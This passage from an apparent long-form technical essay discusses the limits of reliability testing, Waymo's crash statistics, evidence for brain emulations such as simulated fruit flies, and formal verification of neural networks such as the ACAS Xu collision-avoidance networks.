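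Other branches of engineering rely on a different fact about a system's internals, which is that its behaviour is continuous. If a beam carries ten tonnes, it will also carry five, so one test covers a range of loads. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that software lacks this continuity. It fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, not when some measurable stress gets too high.

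### How long a test without failures must last

People may be satisfied if failures are rare enough, since they often don't need certainty about every input. They can use statistics to work out how much testing it takes to show that failures are this rare.

Software does not wear out, and in the simplest case a given input either always triggers a fault or never does. But inputs arrive unpredictably, so failures occur as if at random. Suppose a system receives K inputs an hour, each with a small probability p of causing a failure. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is (1 − p)ᴷᵗ, which is very close to e^(−λt), where λ = Kp is the average number of failures per hour.

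A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below λ per hour must run the test long enough that a system with that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing. This means e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = (ln 20)/λ, or about 3/λ hours without a failure. If the system fails once, the required test time rises to about 4.7/λ hours in total.

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
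|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Here "95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate of λ or worse would pass the test at most one time in 20. The probability that a system that passes has a failure rate below λ need not be 95%, because it also depends on how much reason people had to trust the design before the test.

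Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar answer with a different argument. They imagine an observer who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for some period without failing. The observer should give the system an even chance of running that long again without failing. After 1,000 hours, for example, the observer should give it a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours and a 99% chance of surviving the next ten. Testing can therefore support modest reliability claims, but it would take a billion hours of testing without failure to justify an even chance of surviving another billion.

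### Failure rates too low to test

The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from civil aviation, which commonly requires less than one catastrophic failure per billion operating hours. Littlewood and Strigini do not think this is excessive. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from any one critical system, and an aircraft has many of these systems.

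In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test whether a system meets a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

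One shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from how quickly the program improves. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on six programs. For one of them, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The last bugs take so long to find because they are the ones that show up least often. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

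The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Testers could feasibly confirm the one-in-a-million figure, but not the independence. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours, 1,000 times more often than independence would imply. Testers would most likely see no joint failure in 100 years of testing. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together much more often than independence would imply.

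Computers are now fast enough to weaken the argument about time. With 10,000 processors each running a flight-control program 1,000 times faster than real time, three billion hours of operation could be simulated in under two weeks. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that simulation has made much longer tests feasible, and stress that they never proposed a fixed numerical limit. But they argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that checks the outputs can be trusted. If the simulator omits something, as the early-warning radar's model omitted the moon, longer runs will not reveal the mistake.

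All these calculations also assume that the tests resemble real use. The keypad lock opens about once in a million attempts for people who enter random codes and every time for someone who knows the code, so its failure rate depends on who is using it as well as on the lock. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, the reliability of an operating system differed greatly between sites, and nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another.

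Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, conclude that testing alone is insufficient for "anything more than everyday risks". They hold that the most critical systems also require near-complete understanding of how they work, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. The limits of testing support the first claim better than the second. Because of those limits, some evidence besides behaviour is needed, but an upper bound on the system's number of states is such evidence and requires very little understanding of how the system works.

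### Driverless cars

Everyday risks include some serious ones. Human drivers injure people often enough for a large fleet of driverless cars to be compared with them within a few years. The best evidence comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities using software that relies heavily on trained neural networks. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes these crash rates, which count crashes regardless of who was at fault:

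| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Anyone reported injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The benchmark comes from police reports of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same areas, on the types of road that Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers adjust it for where in each city the cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, they also adjust for the estimated 32% that people don't report to the police.

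By the 3/λ rule, a fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate of such crashes is below the benchmark. Waymo's fleet has driven 19 times that distance. Its figures imply about three such crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. Chance could not plausibly explain a gap this large, and showing this does not require understanding the networks.

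Waymo's injury rates may make its driving look safer than it is, because its cars often travel empty. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of the miles they now drive in California. A car driven by a human always has at least one person in it who could be hurt. Empty cars cannot explain the figures for people outside the car, though. Waymo counts seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with a predicted 93, and nine that injured cyclists, compared with a predicted 65.

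Waymo analysed its own data, but an independent study in July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that its cars crashed less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the human rate of 4.06 (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). An average over several cities can hide one where the cars do worse. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception, although injury crashes there were 84% below the benchmark in Waymo's own figures.

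The evidence also applies only to the conditions in which Waymo collected it. Analysts have pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and that catastrophic crashes are rare (Quartz (2026)). American road crashes kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, so at the national rate 271 million miles would involve about three deaths, too few to measure a reduction precisely. Waymo also keeps updating its software, so no single version drove all those miles. Littlewood and Strigini warn that any fix can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failures after the fix can show that it hasn't.

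Waymo could gather this evidence because the failure rate it has to beat is fairly high. If its cars average 15 miles an hour, the human benchmark for serious-injury crashes is about three per million hours, about 3,000 times the aircraft-system limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. At that speed, the fleet has driven for about 18 million hours. To show a rate below the aircraft limit, it would have to drive for more than 160 times as long without a failure.

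Waymo had to put its cars on public roads before it could collect crash data. It describes the data as "retrospective validation" and uses a separate safety case, a structured argument backed by several kinds of evidence, to decide whether its software is ready to drive.

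## Emulating a mechanism that nobody understands

Contrary to premise 4, the original brain could serve as an independent specification for its emulation. Programmers already use old software this way. When they rewrite a program, they often run the old and new versions on the same inputs and investigate any differences. They don't need a written account of what the old version does, and they may not know why it does it.

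The comparison is harder with a brain. Neurons behave partly at random, so a person who could relive the same moment might act differently. At most, an emulation can be expected to do the things the original might have done, about as often. The original is also unlikely to be available for comparison. To map a brain's wiring in enough detail, researchers must preserve the brain chemically after death and cut it into slices that are often only tens of nanometres thick, as Zanichelli and colleagues explain. They can then compare the emulation only with earlier recordings or with other animals, whose brains are wired differently.

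Comparing only the behaviour of a copy and its original has all the limits of black-box testing. But someone who copies a system piece by piece also knows what the pieces are and how they connect, which can be enough for a proof.

### The part-by-part argument

Suppose a machine has many components, each with an internal state. At every clock tick, each component receives signals from the components connected to it. These signals and its current state determine what it sends out and its next state. Someone builds a copy with the same connections, in which every component starts in the same state as its counterpart and responds in exactly the same way.

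The copy will then do what the original does on every input. The proof is by induction, as with Dijkstra's loop. The two machines match at the start. If they match after n ticks and receive the same input from outside, every component in the copy has the same state and the same incoming signals as its counterpart. Each component therefore sends the same signals and enters the same state as its counterpart, so the machines also match after n + 1 ticks.

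This proof covers inputs that nobody has tried, yet it uses no facts about what the machine is for or how its components achieve that purpose. It therefore disproves the unstated premise that evidence about all inputs requires understanding the mechanism. The proof does require knowing how each component responds, but that may be much easier than understanding the whole.

Copies of physical components are only approximate, so it also matters whether small errors grow. Suppose that each tick adds an error of at most ε and multiplies any existing error by at most L. After n ticks, the error is at most ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹). If L is less than 1, this stays below ε/(1 − L). For example, if ε is 0.001 and L is 0.9, the error stays below 0.01. But if L is 1.1, the error could reach about 138 after 100 ticks, which is about 138,000 times the most a single tick can add.

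A copy whose errors grow might still be useful. Climate models can estimate how often it will rain in Paris decades from now, though not whether it will rain on a particular day. An emulation might similarly get a person's habits right while failing to predict particular choices. The proof doesn't show that it would, so people would have to test for it.

### A chip copied from photographs

The MOS 6502 and its close variants were the processors in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an early Atari games console. Decades later, a team called Visual6502 copied the chip without using its designers' plans. They dissolved the packaging in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope in 72 overlapping tiles, and traced the wires and transistors using software and manual labelling. They found 3,510 transistors this way and inferred another 1,018, of a kind the photographs did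 not capture, from the pattern of connections.

The resulting simulation computes the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording (*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, 2017) used it to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall for ten seconds each, long enough for the games to start up and draw pictures. Nobody played the games, because the simulation ran at roughly a thousandth of the chip's real speed and nobody had reconstructed the joystick hardware.

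A digital chip suits the part-by-part argument well. Engineers know exactly how a transistor responds, and it responds the same way every time. Small errors also disappear almost at once, because each signal counts as either high or low. If the voltage of a high signal is slightly off, the next component still treats it as high and sends out a clean signal.

Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would reveal how the chip works if researchers had complete data. They chose a processor because they could check the answer. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries out an operation such as adding two numbers, stores the result and moves on to the next instruction.

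One of these methods is to damage part of a brain and see what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording applied it by forcing each transistor on, one at a time, and checking whether each game could still draw its first picture.

| Games that no longer started | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

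The 186 transistors perform simple, general operations that one game happened to need while starting up and the others did not. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might instead conclude that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors". Other methods were similarly misleading. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they had no direct role in setting it. One analysis identified the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but it revealed little about how the chip processes information. Jonas and Kording concluded that their results fell well short of a satisfying understanding of the chip, even though they could record every transistor at every moment.

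So methods that do not explain a mechanism can still copy it accurately. The Visual6502 team, however, already knew how transistors work and what chips of that era usually contain, so they could fill in the 1,018 transistors they couldn't see. They also knew what the games should look like.

The damage experiment also shows that three working games are only weak evidence that the simulation is accurate. A jammed transistor is much like a mistake in copying one, and about 45% of these mistakes would not have stopped any of the games from starting. A tester who tried only two of the games would also have missed every mistake that affects only the third. The best reason to trust the parts of the simulation that the games don't test is that the team traced the chip carefully.

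### Understanding the parts but not the brain

Supporters of brain emulation hope that brains are like the 6502 in this respect. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom treated emulation as a very large engineering problem that people might solve by extending existing technology. Sandberg wrote in 2013 that emulation requires understanding the brain's parts and how they interact, but not the brain as a whole. The economist Robin Hanson took the same view in *The Age of Em* (2016). On this view, researchers need a map of the connections and a model of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones.

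In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) objects that this leaves open which properties of the brain an emulation must copy. The task seems feasible, though extremely difficult, if copying the wiring is enough, but the path is much less clear if the brain's chemistry matters too. The roadmap covers eleven levels of detail, from individual molecules up to single equations that describe whole populations of neurons. The 6502 team knew in advance that transistors were the right level.

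Neurons can be much stranger than transistors. When a baby mammal suckles, certain neurons in its mother's brain fire together every few minutes and release pulses of the hormone oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. The physiologist Gareth Leng and other researchers spent decades working out how these neurons produce the pulses. In their 2008 model, the neurons release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. A textbook model of a neuron would leave out this release from the dendrites.

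A neuron's response can also depend on events from hours earlier. An animal that feels sick a few hours after eating an unfamiliar food learns to avoid that food. In 2015 Adaikkan and Rosenblum found a likely reason: a new taste sets off chemical changes in some neurons that begin within half an hour and last for several hours. A researcher who measured how these neurons respond over a few seconds would miss these changes, much as a tester can miss a counter inside a sealed machine.

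Some researchers who want emulation to succeed conclude from such cases that it will require understanding the brain. Their most serious objection is that mistakes could go unnoticed. The oxytocin researchers knew that their model had to produce a pulse every few minutes, so when it didn't, they knew something was missing and kept looking. Someone who emulates a whole brain without understanding it doesn't know what most of its circuits should do. They can't tell which part is wrong if the emulation behaves oddly, and they could miss a silent circuit that should produce pulses while the emulation still behaves normally.

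This objection shows that people need to know what the circuits do, but not that they need to be able to explain it. The oxytocin researchers could have used a recording of the pulses to tell when their model was wrong, even if they had no idea what oxytocin was for. In principle, someone could record a whole brain's activity and require the emulation to reproduce it.

Nobody has such recordings. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers have simultaneously recorded about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain, about half the neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*, and about 1% of a mouse's brain. The recordings last minutes or hours, and most are too slow to capture individual signals. They are also passive, so they show which neurons are active together but often not which ones cause the others to fire. The objection is likely to hold for a long time for anything larger than a small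 fish.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Maps of the wiring have improved much faster than recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first roundworm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. Researchers now have complete maps of the brain and nerve cord of adult fruit flies. In mammals, they have mapped about a cubic millimetre at a time. One such piece of human brain contains about 16,000 neurons, and people have fully checked only 104 of them.

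Even a perfect wiring map would be compatible with many different patterns of neural activity, because it doesn't show how strongly or how quickly each neuron responds. *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* (Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2017) describes realistic models of this kind as "necessarily underconstrained", however good the data on connections.

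Recordings can help choose between these patterns. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* cites theoretical work showing that if the wiring is known, recordings from a small subset of neurons can be enough to determine what the rest are doing. This is encouraging for emulation, because nobody can record every neuron in a large brain. But the approach depends on having the right wiring and the right kind of model. In simulations where researchers fitted one artificial network to recordings from part of another, the two sometimes worked by different mechanisms even though they had the same general design.

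The most direct test so far of what wiring can do by itself is *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, October 2026). The team built a network of 172,433 very simple model neurons from a wiring map of one female fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. They took all the settings from an earlier model and adjusted none of them. They wrote down what would count as success, then stimulated 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew.

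Seven of the 15 pathways passed. For instance, sugar-sensing neurons activated the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, and bitter-sensing neurons suppressed that activation. The earlier model's designers had tuned the strength of its connections to produce the sugar response, but not the bitter suppression. When the researchers shuffled the connections but kept the number each neuron had, these responses vanished, so they depended on which neurons were connected to which.

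The failures show how each condition of the part-by-part argument can break down in a brain:

- **Connections.** A neuron called the giant fibre triggers the fly's escape jump, partly through electrical connections that do not appear on the map. In the model its signal never reached the jumping muscle's neuron until the researchers added a connection by hand.
- **Components.** The software that predicts which chemical each neuron releases got one important neuron wrong, so a cell that calms its neighbours in the fly excites them in the model.
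- **Starting state.** A map doesn't record what the neurons were doing. Two steering neurons turn a walking fly partly by reducing activity that is already going on in the legs on one side. In a silent model there was nothing to reduce, and stimulating these neurons turned the simulated fly the wrong way.
- **Growth of errors.** In a real fly, 5 to 10% of the cells in one layer of the smell system respond to a given odour. In the model 68% did, and nearly the same cells responded whatever the odour, because two groups of neurons excited each other in a loop that continued after the odour had gone.

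The researchers could bring the smell system into the normal range by cutting the strength of one class of connections to 15% of its original value, but they knew to do this only because other biologists had measured the real figure. Repairing the giant fibre likewise depended on somebody knowing that flies jump. These repairs support the objection that people can't correct a bottom-up model unless they know what it should do.

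Supporters of emulation can reply that brains must tolerate errors, because they keep working while cells misfire and die. The fly model supports this up to a point. Minnick and colleagues put it in a simulated body and had it look for three sources of odour. After they removed a random 20% of its neurons, it still found an average of 2.5 sources. But when they removed only the 1% with the most connections, it found none and could barely move its legs. Random errors may largely cancel out, but an error that affects every cell of one type does not. LSD, for example, acts on a few types of receptor, and a tenth of a milligram can alter a person's perceptions for hours.

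### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company that aims to emulate brains, released a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks across sand towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then starts to eat, while dots representing its neurons light up beside it. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced on social media that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly, and millions of people saw the posts.

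A few days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained that the team had made the fly by joining several models that other researchers had already published.

| Part of the demonstration | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Response to taste and dust | A model of about 140,000 simple neurons based on a fly's wiring diagram |
| Decision to walk, turn, groom or feed | A few output neurons in that model, which rules set by hand translate into commands |
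| Movements of the legs and body | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Body | A physical model with 87 joints, based on X-ray scans |
| Activity in the visual system | A separate, trained model, which has little effect on what the fly does |

The wiring diagram therefore helps select what the fly does next, but does not produce the movements. Eon Systems compares the output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let people predict where the car will go without simulating its engine. The team used only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals from a real fly's brain to its body.

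The visual model comes from Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. It has predicted the responses of real neurons well, but they trained it on a visual task as well as using the wiring. Eon describes the model's activity in its fly as "decorative".

The company acknowledged other limitations too. Its fly can't learn, and has no hunger, hormones or moods that would make it respond differently at different times. The link between the neurons' activity and the body's movements is somewhat arbitrary. In its post, the company warned readers not to take the results as proof that structure alone can produce everything a fly does. It didn't call the fly an "upload" there, and Andregg has since argued that uploading comes in degrees.

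Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* explains why the video is poor evidence even for a partial upload. (The foundation is a nonprofit that supports brain emulation research, so it has no general objection to the goal.) The body can already walk and groom, and it turns almost any signal into something that looks like a step. The surroundings are also so simple that there may be only one sensible thing to do at each moment. A three-line program could make the body groom if it is dusty, eat if it tastes sugar and otherwise walk towards the food, and viewers would probably not notice the difference.

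This criticism applies more to the video than to the model behind it. The wiring-based model had earlier predicted which neurons cause feeding and grooming, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of its predictions. Those experiments are much better evidence than the video that the model captures something about a fly's brain, because they tested particular neurons and the predictions could easily have been wrong.

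### A worm's brain in a fly's body

*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, August 2026) showed how misleading lifelike movement can be. The neuroscientists connected the wiring diagram of a roundworm to the body of a fly. The worm has no legs and only 302 neurons, fewer than a fly uses just to control its leg muscles.

The simulated fly body had 148 sensors, which reported the positions and movements of its joints. The researchers fed these signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons in random combinations. They then trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the network when the simulated fly moved more like real walking flies. They left the worm's wiring unchanged.

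The fly walked very realistically, with natural joint angles and coordinated legs. Brunton and colleagues call the result "biologically meaningless", because worms wriggle and their neurons have nothing to do with walking. All the learning took place in the trained network, and the worm's wiring only supplied it with signals varied enough to be useful. They say random wiring would have worked just as well, although they do not report trying it. The journal's editors considered the evidence for the main claim solid but asked for more analysis.

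In both Eon's fly and the worm-driven fly, researchers had trained part of the system to move like a fly, so its fly-like movement is almost no evidence about the rest of the system. This problem is more serious than the general limits of testing. More hours of realistic walking would not help, because a system with entirely the wrong brain also walks realistically.

Control experiments can help show what produces an emulation's behaviour. Minnick and colleagues linked their fly network to a simulated body with two fixed, hand-written rules, and did not train any part of the system. They released 20 simulated flies in nine arenas with a total of 32 odour sources, many of them behind walls. The flies reached 95% of the sources. With the network's wiring shuffled, but the same body and rules, they reached 18%. When the researchers switched off the senses and replayed the successful flies' leg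 commands from a slightly different starting angle, the body reached 2%.

The fly's real wiring clearly matters here, but it does less than these figures suggest. One of the hand-written rules compares the odour on the fly's two sides and turns the fly towards the stronger side. The network supplies a single number for the strength of the attraction, and a negative number would turn the fly away instead. The researchers removed the part of the brain that produces this number, and the fly stopped finding odours. When they set the number by hand, it found them all again. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the wiring computes the turn.

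The emulated flies also navigated well while more than two-thirds of the cells in that layer of the smell system were firing, about ten times too many. Checking only whether they reached the food would not have revealed this error.

### Tests of fidelity

A test of an emulation should therefore measure how closely it corresponds to the original rather than how well it performs. In an analogy from the Carboncopies Foundation, a display that shows the right time because someone feeds it a list of times is not a working copy of a clock. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025), by two of the foundation's researchers, proposes testing both the activity inside an emulation and its behaviour.

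They suggest checking the internal activity by measuring how often neurons fire, how the gaps between signals vary, which neurons fire together and how the network responds to a stimulus. They suggest checking an emulated person's behaviour with standard psychological tests. In one, people see a series of letters and say when the current letter matches the one a certain number of steps earlier. Others test planning, language, movement and social understanding. Testers could also ask about personal memories. If the original person was dyslexic, the emulation should be dyslexic too, and a better score would be evidence that the emulation is inaccurate.

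Some checks don't require the original brain. A computer simulates a brain in short time steps, and if the steps are too long, neurons may fire in unison when they shouldn't. Testers can run the emulation again with shorter steps and see whether the result changes. This tests whether the computer is solving the model's equations accurately, but not whether they are the right equations.

Linssen and Koene think even a comprehensive set of tests would be necessary but not sufficient. There is no agreement on which tests to include or what scores would be good enough. Becoming an emulation might also change someone's personality and goals, so Linssen and Koene suggest testing soon afterwards, before such changes become hard to distinguish from errors. Small errors that no test detects could still add up. If the map of the brain misses some connections between neurons, for example, the person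 might lose some memories, and testers would discover this only if they asked about those memories.

Zanichelli and colleagues instead rate existing brain models from 0 to 3 on each of ten dimensions. The dimensions include how much of the brain a model covers, how accurate its wiring is, whether its connections can change and whether it includes chemicals that alter how neurons respond. No model scores highly on every dimension, and some features are missing from all of them. The ratings show what a model leaves out, but they mostly describe which features it includes, and a model that includes every feature can still represent them inaccurately.

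The most informative tests may be those that interfere with the system. Researchers can silence a particular neuron in a living fly and in its emulation and see whether the two change in the same way. The worm-driven fly would fail because it has no counterpart to most of a fly's neurons. A model that passed many such tests, on neurons its builders had not used to adjust it, would be hard to dismiss as an imitation. Zanichelli and colleagues also want any standard evaluation to include responses to controlled interference, and point out that the field does not yet have a standard evaluation. Researchers can run these tests on flies, worms and young fish, but on an individual person they could run very few before the scan and none afterwards.

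### A faithful copy can still behave badly

Even a perfect fidelity score would not show that an emulation behaves correctly, because the original may have faults. The 6502 has a well-known bug in an instruction that reads an address from two neighbouring bytes of memory. If a boundary between 256-byte blocks separates them, the chip takes the second byte from the wrong place. A faithful copy has to make the same mistake, since some programs may depend on it. An accurate copy would therefore fail a specification that required the chip to always read the right address.

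The same is true of people. If nobody knows whether someone would take a large bribe, a flawless emulation of that person doesn't answer that question. Showing that the emulation is faithful lets people apply what they know about the original to the emulation, but it doesn't add to what they know. Some of that knowledge may not apply, because an emulation can face situations that its original never faced, such as running at 100 times normal speed.

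A system can also meet a specification without being a faithful copy of anything. Suppose an engineer uses a simplified model of a fly's brain to steer a small robot, and wants to be sure that the robot never drives into a wall. Even if the model is wrong about flies in many ways, the engineer only needs to show that its calculations turn the robot away in time for every reading the sensors can produce.

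## Proving properties of a learned network without understanding it

An engineer can sometimes prove that a robot steered by a neural network will never drive into a wall, even if nobody knows how the network works. The network's parameters and the rules for combining them are a complete mathematical description of what it computes, and a computer can analyze that description like any other formula. So the missing understanding in premise 4 doesn't always prevent a proof, though the missing specification is harder to get around.

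### A network with two units

Many networks use a simple unit called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. ReLU(3) is 3, for example, and ReLU(−3) is 0. Two of these units make a tiny network:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose x can be any number from 0 to 2, and the specification requires y never to exceed 1. There are infinitely many inputs, so nobody can test them all.

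The simplest method is to work out the range of each quantity in turn. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The difference, y, therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that y never exceeds 1, because they don't take into account that both units receive the same x. The first unit outputs 2 only when x is 2, and the second then outputs 1, not 0.

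Splitting the problem at x = 1 fixes this. If x is at most 1, the second unit outputs zero, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is at least 1, both units pass on their inputs, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1. Every x falls into one of these cases, so y never exceeds 1. The proof doesn't require knowing what the network is for.

Each case is easy to check because every unit stays either on or off, which makes the network a linear formula. But a network with n units that could be either on or off has up to 2ⁿ cases, so thirty such units can give about a billion. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking such networks is NP-complete by showing how to turn any logic puzzle of a well-known hard type into a network. No known method is fast on every instance of an NP-complete problem.

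### How verifiers skip most of the cases

Programs that verify networks rarely have to check every combination, because the ranges alone determine whether some units are on or off. In the example, x is never negative, so the first unit is always on and only the second could be either.

Modern verifiers also put straight-line bounds on the units that remain in doubt. A ReLU's output is never less than its input, so ReLU(x − 1) is at least x − 1. Therefore y is at most x − (x − 1), which is 1, and this proves the specification without splitting. The bound depends on which line is chosen. A ReLU's output is also never less than zero, but this shows only that y is at most x, and so at most 2. The best verifiers adjust the slopes of these lines automatically to get the tightest result.

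If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier can use a method called branch and bound, which splits one unit into its on and off cases and recalculates the bounds for each. Suppose 40 units could each be on or off, and the verifier splits one of them. If the new bounds prove the property in the "off" case, that proof covers all of the roughly 550 billion combinations of the other 39 units, and the verifier only needs to split the "on" case further. It stops when it has proved the property in every remaining case or found a counterexample, an input that violates the specification.

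### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

*Reluplex* was an early demonstration on a realistic system, ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table that needed more than 2 GB of memory. This worried its developers because certified aircraft computers have little memory to spare, so they explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that took up less than 3 MB in total.

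Each network had 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scored five pieces of advice, which were "clear of conflict" (no need to turn) and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chose the advice with the lowest score.

Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient because the networks' inputs vary continuously, so a fault could lie between the tested points. They also thought people could not reason about large networks by hand, since "their structure renders them incomprehensible to humans". They wrote a program that searches for an input violating a given property. It lets units temporarily break the ReLU rule and then repairs them, splitting a unit only if it keeps needing repair. After it had split about 10% of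 the units, the bounds often settled the rest.

| Required behaviour | Networks where it holds | Networks where it fails | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | 0 | 0 |
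| The advice is consistent in a certain region, such as "strong right" when a nearby aircraft approaches from the left (four properties) | 1 for each | 0 | 0 |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For the first property, the program took more than four days and 1.5 million splits. Checking every combination for just one network would have required about 10⁹⁰ cases.

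The counterexample to the last property exposed a real fault. The network's advice was inconsistent with the lookup table, as simulations had already suggested, and the plan was to retrain it. The 35 failures of the second property occurred because the networks tended to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft was far away. This was later judged acceptable, so the error was in the specification and the problem was one of validation.

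Katz and colleagues could write specifications because the inputs had plain meanings and the table already recorded what the advice should be. Their proofs covered only the advice. Showing that aircraft following it never collide would also require a proof about how the aircraft move. They suggested this as future work.

### What verifiers can do in 2026

ACAS Xu is now a routine test problem. Some of its properties originally took days to check, but the annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition allows less than two minutes for each. In 2026, thirteen tools competed on 3,373 problems in the main track, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* (2026). The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

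The networks varied greatly in size:

| Networks | Task | Parameters | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Sort sentences into two classes | 4,000 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | Advise aircraft | 13,000 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | Classify small images | 68,000–76,000 | 200 |
| TinyImageNet | Classify small images | 3.6 million | 200 |
| VGGNet16 | Classify photographs | 138 million | 18 |

The 94% figure makes verification look easier than it is. Nearly a third of the problems came from safeNLP, whose networks are tiny, and a basic tool that the organisers included as a baseline solved 46% of all the problems. Network size is also a poor guide to difficulty, because some of the VGGNet16 problems allow only one pixel to change.

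Networks that are easier to verify tend to be less accurate. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a network trained to resist small changes to images classified 57% of its test images correctly, and a verifier could prove for 35% that small changes would not alter the result. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of the same images correctly, but usually without such a proof.

A verifier is itself part of the trusted base, and eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once. One tool did so 955 times, largely because of a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. The organisers include problems with known answers to catch such mistakes. In the longer term they want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as Isabelle does for seL4. (The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded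 errors. Two researchers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.)

### Transformers and language models

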